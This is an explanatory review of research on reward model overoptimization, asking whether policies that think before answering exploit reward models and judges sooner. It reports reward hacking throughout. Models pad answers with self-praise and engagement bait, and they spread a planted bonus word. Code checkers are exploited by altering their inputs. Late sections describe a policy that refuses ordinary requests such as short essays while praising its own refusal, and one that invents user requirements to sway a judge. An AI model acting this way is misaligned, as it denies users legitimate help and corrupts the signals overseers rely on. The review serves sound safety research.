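Here α reflects how much gold reward the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β how quickly those gains shrink. Their values depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

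For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). Gold reward peaks there, at α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147. Beyond that, each additional draw makes the selected answer slightly worse on average. The decline is slow, and gold reward returns to its starting level only at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws.

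For reinforcement learning, the slope of gold reward is α − β − β log d, so gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats.

The position of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β and is very sensitive to it. The idea that a thinking policy might exploit a reward model sooner therefore means, precisely, that its α/β would be lower. Even a modest difference would be easy to see in a plot of gold reward against KL divergence.

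Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the preference data, the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed. A KL penalty didn't improve the curve. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, with the same gold reward as a policy that had stopped training at that distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

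### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, and repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. If a more capable policy were better at finding a reward model's mistakes, the larger policy would be expected to peak at a lower KL divergence.

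This surprised the researchers, who had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. One reason to expect this was that a larger policy might learn more from the same number of training steps, but the 6-billion-parameter policy moved a shorter distance in the same number of steps. Since it peaked at about the same distance as the smaller one, it must have taken more steps to reach its peak.

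Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on the idea that RLHF resembles Bayesian inference. The starting policy acts as the prior, and training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Both policies were first trained to imitate the same human-written demonstrations. If the larger one only imitated them more accurately, exploits may have been about equally common in both at the start, and the same rewards would have amplified them at about the same rate. This explanation fits the theoretical argument that an exploit's starting frequency largely determines when it becomes common.

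This evidence covers only two model sizes, and the models date from 2022. One newer study of larger policies is consistent with it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained chat models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The reward came from GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, which checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question. Every 25 steps, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the policy deserved the credit it had newly earned on individual criteria. At the first check, all three rejected about 39% of it. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points at every policy size.

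The quality of the grader made a much bigger difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise. The policy also exploited much the same kinds of grader mistakes throughout training. In about a third of cases, for example, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them. However, a larger policy could earn new credit faster and so accumulate more undeserved credit, even if the rejected share stayed the same.

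*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that policy size did matter in one setting. Policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were trained to write short stories with thinking switched off. A 4-billion-parameter judge that compared two stories provided the reward, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes provided the gold scores. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460.

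Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge kept rising while its gold rating fell by about 300 Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. A gap that size means the gold model would rate the earlier version's story higher than the later version's about 85% of the time.

These results are not enough to conclude that larger policies exploit judges sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak of the four, so its score had further to fall. When Raychev and colleagues used a judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning, the largest policy kept improving until step 450. They also trained only one policy per setting. Because they measured training in steps rather than nats, the larger policy may simply have moved further with each step, the opposite of what happened to the 6-billion-parameter policy in 2022.

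### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The policy's probabilities then act as an implicit reward, which is higher the more probable an answer has become since the start of training.

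*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the gold score by comparing each summary with one from the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as policies moved away from their starting point, and the reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted them well. With a loose KL limit, policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

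Here the smaller policy was more vulnerable. A model with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion deteriorated less and, under one of the three methods, hardly at all. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the implicit rewards of weaker models depended more on simple features such as length. A policy with less capacity may rely on whichever features are easiest to learn.

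They attribute the deterioration to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose one annotator preferred answer A to answer B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw answer C. The training objective depends only on how A compares with B, so a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B and a policy that always writes C both satisfy it perfectly. Nothing prevents the policy from drifting towards C, even though no one judged C to be good.

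The policies in these experiments learned from a fixed set of answers and never tried out their own, so their overoptimization couldn't have come from planning or searching for exploits. If a thinking policy deteriorates during training, some of the decline may also have a mundane cause that doesn't involve looking for exploits.

### What the preference data can support

Preference data also limit how much a policy can improve, as Aouad and colleagues found. They derive the ceiling from a simple model in which the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of those answers suitable. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most:

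σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. At best, a policy can find the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

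Suppose p is 1% and a developer has 300,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 6,000, and its natural logarithm is about 8.7. A budget of 4 nats allows a gain of up to 2.8σ, and a budget of 8.7 nats allows up to 4.2σ. A larger budget can't raise this ceiling. With 30,000 comparisons, the ceiling would be 3.6σ, so collecting ten times as much data raises it by only about a sixth.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation across dataset sizes. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model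 without training any policies, and they left tests with real training and human preferences to future work.

The ceiling assumes that the starting policy is "reward-blind", meaning that its choice among suitable answers is unrelated to which ones are good. This assumption matters for extended reasoning. Without it, the policy could have information about rewards that didn't come from the comparisons, and the counting argument would fail.

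Language models are not reward-blind, because they have already learned much about what people like from their training text. Such a model might learn from a few comparisons that annotators like reassurance, then work out what would reassure someone in a situation that no comparison covers. Thinking lets it do this for each new prompt, so a thinking policy might improve by more than the formula allows. It could also use the same knowledge to write answers that readers overrate, which the formula does not limit. A KL budget that seems safe given the number of comparisons may therefore be unsafe for a policy that understands people well.

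The formula also assumes that developers collect all their comparisons in advance. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh ones during training. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, its final gold reward should be βd log k higher than with a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, a single round gives a gold reward of 1.2 and four rounds give 4.0. This extrapolation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which could fail if a policy learns to anticipate its graders as training goes on.

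### Extra computation without deliberation

Best-of-n spends more computation on each answer without any deliberation. If gold reward can fall even here, then thinking isn't necessary for the effect.

In a controlled test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree with the gold score except among the answers with the highest proxy scores, where higher proxy scores went with lower gold scores. If this flawed region is the top 5% of answers, then in a random draw of 10, the answer with the highest proxy score comes from it 40% of the time. With 50 draws, this rises to 92%, so a reward model can be right about 95% of answers and still be wrong about nearly every answer it selects.

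In a more realistic test, they trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Gold reward again often rose and then fell as n increased. To counter this, they pick an answer with proxy score r with probability proportional to e^(λr), instead of always taking the top answer. The choice goes from nearly random to nearly greedy as λ grows. The best λ is the one at which a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher gold score among the answers being selected. Finding it requires a sample of gold scores, which a developer has to get from people or from a more expensive model.

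Other selection rules penalize unfamiliar answers, on the theory that reward models make their worst mistakes on text unlike their training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error measures unfamiliarity. They subtract a multiple of this error from each answer's score before selecting the highest-scoring answer.

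They tested the rule on problems with known solutions, so the gold score was whether the answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512 draws. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 draws | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 draws |
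|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On the mathematics problems, the penalty prevents most of the decline. But picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score does almost as well there. It does much better on BIG-Bench Hard, where using the reward model made results worse overall.

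The rule might work less well for a thinking policy. Yu and colleagues trained their network on answers from the same policy whose answers they later selected, so "familiar" means typical of that policy. If a policy already flatters its readers because it reasons about how they will react, flattery is typical and the rule doesn't penalize it. Training the network on the answers in the original preference data would avoid this, but the rule might then penalize good answers that only a thinking policy would write.

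### Is thinking more like size or more like sampling?

Thinking, like greater model size, tends to improve a policy's answers before preference training begins. If thinking and non-thinking policies differed only in this way, the 2022 result would suggest that both peak at about the same KL divergence and that the thinking policy gains less from training.

The proposed explanation for the 2022 result doesn't apply well to policies that reason before answering, because it assumes that both policies being compared start as imitators of the same human demonstrations. Many reasoning policies have already had long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so their initial behaviour comes partly from earlier rewards. A larger policy that answers immediately also has no reasoning steps in which to plan an exploit, and Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to manipulate a reward model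 deliberately.

The comparison with sampling is also imperfect because best-of-n can only choose among answers the policy already gives. With 147 draws, no answer can become more than 147 times as probable, so an exploit that appears once in a million answers remains very rare. Thinking has no such limit, because a plan can make a rare kind of answer likely. On the other hand, best-of-n always selects for the proxy score, while a policy can use its thinking to get the facts right.

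None of these experiments varied the policy's thinking. The policies from 2022 and 2024 had no thinking mode, and Raychev and colleagues switched it off. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the policy's size and the grader, and the best-of-n experiments drew from fixed policies. Researchers could use the 2022 design to test the effect of thinking directly. They would train the same policy with and without thinking against one proxy, measure the KL divergence of the answers alone, and fit α and β to each run. If thinking raised β from 0.4 to 0.5 and left α at 1, the peak would move from 20 nats to 7.

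## Training runs matched except for thinking

Bhaskar and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on the same prompts and against the same reward model, letting only one policy in each pair think before answering. This is the most direct experiment on the question. In their test of speed, the thinking policy began using a planted exploit about 30 training steps before the non-thinking one. The results for exploits the researchers had not planted are more mixed, and the thinking policies also seem to have given better answers.

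### The matched design

The researchers trained two versions each of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the instruct model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They did 40 runs in total, using three training algorithms. The prompts were about 7,500 real user requests, and the main reward model was Skywork, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

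Most pairs began with a warm start, for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 6,000 prompts and wrote a plan before each answer. The thinking policies learned to imitate the plans and the answers, and the non-thinking policies learned to imitate only the answers. Other pairs skipped this stage and started from a base model, with an instruction in the prompt to plan first or to answer directly.

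The main runs used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the others generated for the same prompt. In each of the 120 training steps, the policy generated eight answers to each of 64 prompts. When the researchers had the reward model score the thoughts as well as the answers, the thinking Llama policy's average score across all benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, probably because the reward model had not been trained to judge thoughts.

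The thoughts were about 260 tokens long. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on a hard mathematics problem, so these runs test the effect of a brief plan rather than long deliberation.

### A planted exploit

To compare how quickly the two kinds of policy exploit a flaw, the researchers added a bonus of 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, for using the word "absolutely". If scores are normally distributed, this lifts an average answer to about the 69th percentile. The word doesn't help the reader, so its spread is a clean measure of exploitation. The table gives the share of rollouts (samples of the policy's output) that contained the word.

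| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

At step 70, the thinking policy used the word far more often than the other policy, but by step 100 both used it almost every time. The test can therefore help show whether thinking makes exploitation start sooner. It can't show whether thinking leads to more exploitation in the end, because a policy that already uses the word in every answer can't gain any more from it.

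The KL penalty was too small to have restrained either policy. Going from 1% to 96% requires a divergence of at least 4.3 nats in the output, and going from 3% to 95% at least 3.1. At the main runs' penalty weight of 0.001, a divergence of 4.3 nats incurs a penalty of about 0.004 points, compared with a bonus of 6.81.

### Why the thinking policy was faster

The thinking policy used the word less often at the start, at a rate of 1% compared with 3% for the non-thinking policy. An exploit that is more common at the start takes off sooner, so a head start does not explain the result. A group of eight samples contains the word about 8% of the time at a rate of 1%, and 22% of the time at a rate of 3%. With 64 prompts per step, training could reinforce the word in about 5 groups for the thinking policy and 14 for the non-thinking policy. The simple take-off formula implies that the thinking policy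 should have needed nearly three times as many updates to reach 50%.

The timing narrows down the other explanations. Once the word appeared in 15% to 19% of samples, both policies reached about 95% within 30 steps. They differed most clearly in the first 40 steps, when the thinking policy went from 1% to 15% and the non-thinking policy made no visible progress.

The thoughts may have made the model use "absolutely" more often. Language models tend to repeat words they have just written, so a thought containing "absolutely", or a plan to sound emphatic, makes the word more likely in the answer. Training would then reinforce both the thought and the answer. Samples of the thoughts from the first 40 steps would show whether this happened.

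Another possibility is that other improvements affected the reward more than the word did. Early in training, answers to the same prompt differ in many ways that affect their scores. If the non-thinking policy's answers varied more in quality, the bonus for the word would have had less influence on its updates. Comparing the spread of rewards within each group of answers would help test this.

The thinking policy may also have changed more with each training step, since it generated more text per sample. The researchers measured progress in steps rather than in nats of KL divergence. If the policy did change more per step, it could have learned everything faster, including useful behavior.

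The gap of 77 percentage points between the policies at step 70 does not rule out chance, because the habit spreads so fast that a delay of 30 steps is enough to produce it. The start of the spread depends on a few early samples, and on whether those that contained the word happened to be good answers in other respects. The researchers report no error bars, and they tested the exploit on only one small model. Repeating the runs several times with different random seeds would show how much the delay varies.

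The percentages may also count words in the policy's thoughts, since "rollout" often means everything a policy writes. In that case, some of the 96% may be uses of the word that no user would see. It is less likely that the bonus also applied to the thoughts, because the researchers' method rewards only the visible answer. If it did, the thinking policy could have collected the bonus without changing its answers, and the test would be a poor guide to ordinary training.

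The planning argument doesn't predict this result, because a policy doesn't need a plan to use a single common word. The thinking policy's lead on this easy exploit is therefore some evidence that thinking speeds up learning more generally.

### Exploits that a policy has to look for

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has run experiments with exploits that take more work to find. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. Some flaws are trivial, such as accepting any program that contains a certain comment. Others are difficult for open models. In one of these, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs that it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change the inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages,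 from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. They tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, and various mixtures of exploits and training settings. Unless prompted to look for flaws, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that rise came from honest but faulty attempts that a weak checker had accepted.

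A second experiment suggests that the models lacked the tendency to exploit flaws more than they lacked the ability. EleutherAI trained several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for flaws, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen3 exploited fewer than 5%.

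These are exploits of program checks rather than of a learned reward model, and EleutherAI did not compare models with and without thinking. The results are still evidence against a simple version of the planning argument, which holds that a policy able to work out an exploit will use it. Qwen3-32B could find a third of the flaws but mostly did not exploit them unprompted. "Absolutely" is a different kind of exploit, because a policy can find it by chance without examining the grader.

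### Exploits that nobody planted

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for exploits that arose without a planted bonus. They measured how much several features of the answers changed between the start and the end of ordinary training.

| Average change per answer | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in words | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points | +6.83 | +3.10 |
| Engagement-bait closers | +0.176 | +0.232 |
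| Self-praise | +0.114 | +0.217 |

An engagement-bait closer is an ending designed to keep the user talking, and self-praise is text in an answer that praises the answer's quality. The researchers conclude that non-thinking policies exploit surface features such as bullet lists, while thinking policies exploit subtler ones such as engagement bait.

The non-thinking policy added more than twice as many bullet points as the thinking policy, but self-praise grew nearly twice as much with thinking. The non-thinking policy's increase in closers was about three quarters of the thinking policy's. Both policies therefore learned all three habits, in different proportions. Length, the best-known exploit of reward models, grew by almost the same amount in both.

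Engagement bait and self-praise fit the prediction that thinking favors exploits a person could foresee. Someone trying to impress a grader might well think of calling the answer comprehensive. But the thinking policy may have used fewer bullets because, as the researchers suggest, thinking lets a policy review its presentation and avoid common faults, such as using too many bullet points. If so, part of the difference is an improvement in the writing.

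It is also unclear how far these features are exploits, since a bullet list or an offer to explain a step in more detail can help a reader. The researchers could check by removing the closing line from finished answers and comparing how the reward model and human readers rate the two versions. The table also gives only changes, without each policy's starting levels or error bars. The 0.056 difference for closers could easily be specific to this pair of runs.

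### Signs of real improvement

The thinking policies did better on chat benchmarks. The table shows the average score across three such benchmarks before and after GRPO training. One of them uses a scale from −100 to 100, so some averages are negative.

| Starting point | Before, without thinking | Before, with thinking | After, without thinking | After, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, warm start | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
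| Qwen base, warm start | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama instruct, warm start | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen instruct, warm start | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama base, no warm start | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen base, no warm start | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

The thinking policy finished 3 to 8 points ahead in all six pairs. In the first two pairs, it was already 4.4 and 6.8 points ahead after the warm start, before reinforcement learning, and it then gained less than the non-thinking policy from training against the reward model. In the other four pairs, it gained more. The final scores therefore overstate what thinking contributed during reward-model training in some pairs, but not all.

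Language models grade these benchmarks, and they may score some of the same features highly as the reward model does. Self-praise, for example, could raise scores from both. The benchmarks include some protection against this. One corrects for the length of answers, another for their style, and the third, WildBench, grades each answer against a checklist that people have reviewed. In every pair, the thinking policy scored higher on WildBench, by 2.1 to 12 points, so longer or more heavily formatted answers are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

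Human judgement is a better stand-in for the true goal. In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, the researchers ranked answers from the thinking and non-thinking policies trained from the Llama base model with a warm start, and from a much larger Llama model. They preferred the thinking policy's answer to the non-thinking policy's on 31 prompts (62%), and noticed no significant difference in length between the two.

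With 50 prompts, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 75%. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. The comparison is therefore mild evidence that the thinking policy's answers were better. They are unlikely to have been much worse than the non-thinking policy's, although a confident or flattering answer can also sway people.

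### Tests with known answers

The results look less favorable on tests whose answers a program can check. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with precise instructions, such as to avoid commas. For the pair trained from the Llama base model with a warm start, the score fell during GRPO from 50.5 to 36.8 without thinking and from 56.0 to 36.4 with it. For the Llama instruct pair, it fell from 70.8 to 61.2 without thinking and from 72.3 to 57.1 with it. For the Qwen base pair, it fell by 8.2 points without thinking and 9.6 with it.

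Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop in IFEval scores to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether an answer followed the kind of instruction IFEval tests. IFEval is therefore a useful example of what happens to a skill the reward model can barely measure. Both policies lost some of this skill in exchange for higher scores elsewhere, and the thinking policy lost more in all three pairs. It also started with a higher score each time, so it had more to lose, and in the Qwen pair it still finished 8.4 points ahead.

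The researchers repeated the experiment on the Llama base model with two other reward models: Skywork-V2, a newer and generally stronger version, and ArmoRM, which is weaker. MMLU-Redux, in the last two columns, tests general knowledge with 5,700 questions.

| Reward model | Chat, without thinking | Chat, with thinking | MMLU-Redux, without thinking | MMLU-Redux, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
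| None (before training) | 7.1 | 11.5 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Skywork | 32.1 | 35.4 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-V2 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 55.6 | 47.7 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 | 58.9 | 54.6 |

Under Skywork-V2, the thinking policy had the best chat score in the table and the worst knowledge score, which fell 13.4 points during training. The non-thinking policy's knowledge score fell 4.1 points. Under ArmoRM, the drops were 6.5 points with thinking and 0.8 without. The sampling error for a test with this many questions is less than a point, so the choice of questions can't explain these drops.

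The researchers conclude that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat while a weak one damages it, especially with thinking. ArmoRM fits that account. Training with it also lowered the thinking policy's creative writing score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.0 for the non-thinking policy. But the largest loss of knowledge occurred with the stronger reward model, so its strength can't be the whole explanation.

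These falls resemble overoptimization, because a judged score rose while a checked score dropped. But the thinking policy trained with Skywork-V2 may instead have become worse at answering multiple-choice questions after training only on chat. Its score on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, improved from 30.5 to 33.7, so it hadn't simply forgotten what it knew.

Switching the warm-start data to example plans and answers from GPT-4.1-mini also lowered the thinking policy's MMLU-Redux score, from 68.2 to 56.3 under the original Skywork model, while the non-thinking policy's score rose slightly. So a large drop can occur without changing the reward model. Thinking policies seem more prone to such drops, but it isn't clear that they cause them by exploiting errors in the reward model.

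### Other paired runs

*Thinking LLMs*, which came out a year earlier, makes a similar comparison. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without thoughts, using the same judge, data and training objective. In each round of training, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and the researchers trained the policy with DPO on the best and the worst. In the thinking version, the policy wrote a draft and a critique before its final answer. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that corrects for response length.

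| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| With thinking | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |

The thinking policy started well behind the non-thinking policy, overtook it in the second round and declined slightly in the fourth, while the non-thinking policy was still improving. Faster overoptimization would produce an earlier peak like this. However, the drop is only 1.7 points on a benchmark of 805 prompts, and a version with less specific instructions for thinking improved through all four rounds.

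The researchers also suppressed the most obvious exploit, which was answer length. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, and without a correction the non-thinking policy's answers grew by about 15% in a single round. So the researchers subtracted a length penalty from both policies' scores. This makes the comparison of quality fairer, but it means the experiment can't show which policy would have exploited length more.

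On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a non-thinking policy scored 51.3% when asked for only the final number, down from 69.7% before training. The thinking policies did even worse. Only 2.2% of the training prompts were mathematical, and the researchers consider their set-up unsuited to the subject. The thinking policies also lost more accuracy on MMLU-Redux, which likewise tests material that the training largely left out.

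Over four rounds of training in *Thinking LLMs*, the thoughts became 30% shorter with the instruction to draft and critique and 61% shorter with the general instruction. But in a run by Bhaskar and colleagues that started from the Llama base model without a warm start, the thoughts grew longer during training. Training against a reward model evidently doesn't always favor more thinking, even when thinking helps.

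A third pair of runs used a larger model and much longer answers. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to several thousand words. Their reward combined a learned model of writing quality, a score for hitting the right length, and a score for correct format without repetition. They used no KL penalty. The thinking policy's writing score was near zero in the first steps, while the policy learned to separate its thoughts from its answer. Its score then overtook the non-thinking policy's and levelled off higher.

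Evaluations differ on whether the texts improved as much as the score. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing tasks, the thinking policy earned an Elo rating of 1221 and the non-thinking policy 668. That gap implies the thinking policy would win about 96% of direct comparisons. On WritingBench, which has 1,200 tasks scored from 1 to 10, the thinking policy averaged 8.12 and the non-thinking policy 8.04.

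The Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the language model from which Wu and colleagues had built their writing reward model. The two may favour the same features, in which case a policy trained to score well with one would also score well with the other. WritingBench uses a separate model trained on human ratings. The results fit what one would expect if much of the thinking policy's gain were exploitation, but they could have other explanations. Four in ten Arena-Write tasks call for more than 2,000 words, and the thinking policy was better at reaching the requested length. Wu and colleagues also warn that a single scoring model may give strong systems nearly the same marks. They collected human judgements only for their final model, which had extra training on books and articles and no non-thinking version for comparison.

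### The missing gold reward

None of these paired experiments reports both proxy and gold reward throughout training, and none repeats the test with "absolutely". Their benchmark results can't show whether or when each policy passed the point where gold reward starts to fall.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical policies against lists of criteria, in runs that differed only in the grader. With the weak grader, training reward rose until about the end of the run, but the policy's score on HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the policy was still improving at the last measurement. The same design would work for studying thinking, using one grader and two policies that differ only in their thinking.

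The choice of gold reward also matters. Even when the policy was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the criteria preferred it to the original model, while equally capable judges who assessed answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. A gold model that scored answers on the same criteria would not have detected these losses. That would be a serious problem when evaluating a thinking policy, which can plan to cover every item a grader might look for.

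*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit a paired experiment. Every 20 steps, the researchers test the policy on unfamiliar prompts and have each answer graded by both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. They record the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. They also track the reward on the training task itself, to avoid mistaking slow learning for resistance to exploitation. That check matters for thinking policies, which often start slowly. The thinking policy in *LongWriter-Zero* gained almost no reward from its writing in its first steps, so it would have shown little exploitation at that stage however vulnerable it was.

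## Training runs in which the judge reasons

A judge, like a policy, can reason before producing its output. This might make it harder to exploit, because a judge that works through an answer should detect padding or a false claim. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, compares judges that reason with judges that don't by training policies against both. The policies answered without reasoning, so the runs also show how thoroughly a policy can exploit a judge through trial and error alone.

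### Small judges that imitate a large one

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before giving an answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score straight away. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

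The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, all in versions that answer without reasoning first. The proxy reward was the judge's expected score. If a judge assigned a probability of 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the policy received 7.4. The researchers also scored each policy's answers to 1,000 separate prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge. In preliminary runs, policies had learned to write answers designed to trick the judge, so the researchers instructed every judge to treat such answers as very poor.

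All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges became severely overoptimized. Most reached the maximum proxy reward of 9 while their gold reward fell. Larger judges delayed this fall and allowed gold reward to peak higher, much as larger reward models did in 2022, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall.

### A late surge in gold reward

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum proxy reward, but their gold reward kept rising. It rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Judged by these two scores alone, the runs succeeded without overoptimization.

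The researchers then read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay, while presenting the refusal as correct and praising its own response. It did this consistently across the answers they read. In one example, the gold judge accepted the refusal as correct and gave it a 9. The researchers tried several new versions of the gold judge's instructions, some aimed at this exact pattern, but the judge still didn't detect it.

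The policy had no hidden thoughts in which to plan the exploit. It found the exploit by trial and error, having written at least 700,000 scored answers by step 700. The exploit combines several features, and according to the planning argument, thinking policies have their clearest advantage in finding such combinations. But a non-thinking policy can probably assemble one gradually if each part earns a little extra reward by itself. The sharp rise also matches the take-off calculation for an exploit that starts out rare.

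Given enough training, a policy can therefore find a strong exploit without thinking. The runs don't show whether a thinking policy would have found the same exploit at step 100 instead of step 700, because none of them included one.

### When the gold judge is wrong

Experiments that use a model for the gold reward assume that it will continue to measure quality reliably as the policy changes. That assumption failed here, because the gold reward rose while the policy's answers became useless to anyone who wanted an essay. A rising gold reward therefore doesn't prove that answers are improving, since the policy may have found an exploit that works on both judges.

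The exploit also worked on a different judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the same Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and not far below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The questions were different too, and GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's harder technical questions, and the two Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark as the Llama one.

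The researchers also trained a Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time. That policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, almost level with o3. In its answers, the policy added invented requirements to the user's request, met them, and praised the answer for doing so. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the competing answer down for missing them.

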